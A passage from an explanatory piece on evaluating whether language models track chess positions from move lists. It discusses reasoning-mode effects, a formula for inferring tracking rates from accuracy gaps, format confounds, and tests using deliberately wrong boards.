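
Reasoning mode also makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the moves-only questions with reasoning and many without it. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning but only 256 for an answer, so a reasoning model had room to replay the game in writing. A model that does this is tracking the state partly in its written text, so its correct answers don't show that its activations represented the board when it read the last move. Researchers test for that representation in networks that predict chess moves directly.

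### What the gap can and cannot measure

Even with identical questions, the drop in accuracy is not the same as the rate of tracking errors. Let a be the accuracy with the board shown and h the accuracy with only the moves. Suppose that the model tracks the right board in a share t of cases and then answers as well as if it had seen the board. With a wrong board, it still gives a correct answer in a share g of cases. Then

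h = t × a + (1 − t) × g, so t = (h − g) / (a − g).

In an invented example, a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly with the board and 70 percent without it. If a wrong board never leads to a correct answer (g = 0), the model tracks the position 78 percent of the time. If a wrong board leads to a correct answer half the time (g = 0.5), it tracks the position 50 percent of the time. The 20-point gap is compatible with both. The misplaced pawn on h7 doesn't affect answers about White's legal moves, so g is high for errors of that kind. Asking what stands on h6 would expose the mistake.

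The formula also assumes that the model uses a correctly tracked board as well as it uses a printed one. Misreading FEN lowers a, which makes the model's tracking look better than it is and can push t above 100 percent. A printed board can also help a model that had already tracked the position correctly, because the model can reread it at every step of a calculation. The gap then overstates the tracking errors.

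Changing the format therefore adds a second possible cause of any difference in scores. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding the piece list to a FEN raised its score by 9 points, so a difference of that size between a move list and a FEN could come from presentation alone. A much higher score with the FEN shows that supplying the board helps, but not whether the model lacked the position, had it in a form it couldn't use to answer the question, or simply handled the new prompt better.

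A better comparison would keep the moves in both prompts and add the board to only one. The moves contain clues to the players' skill and style, so on questions about which move comes next, replacing them with the board could change the model's preferences as well as its information about the position. The experimenter could present the board in two or three formats to see how much the result depends on presentation, and include questions about single squares, which a model with the wrong board would rarely answer correctly.

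Giving the model a deliberately wrong board would show whether it uses the board. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by printing the correct grid with a FEN in which two pieces had swapped places. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's errors on questions about further moves rose from 1 percent to 9 percent, so it did not always rely on the grid when the two disagreed.

None of this works directly for a network trained only on move lists, because its vocabulary cannot express a position, and training it to accept one would change the network. The closest equivalent is to edit the board representation in its activations while leaving the input moves unchanged. This supplies a position in the network's own format, but it depends on the experimenter having identified that format correctly.
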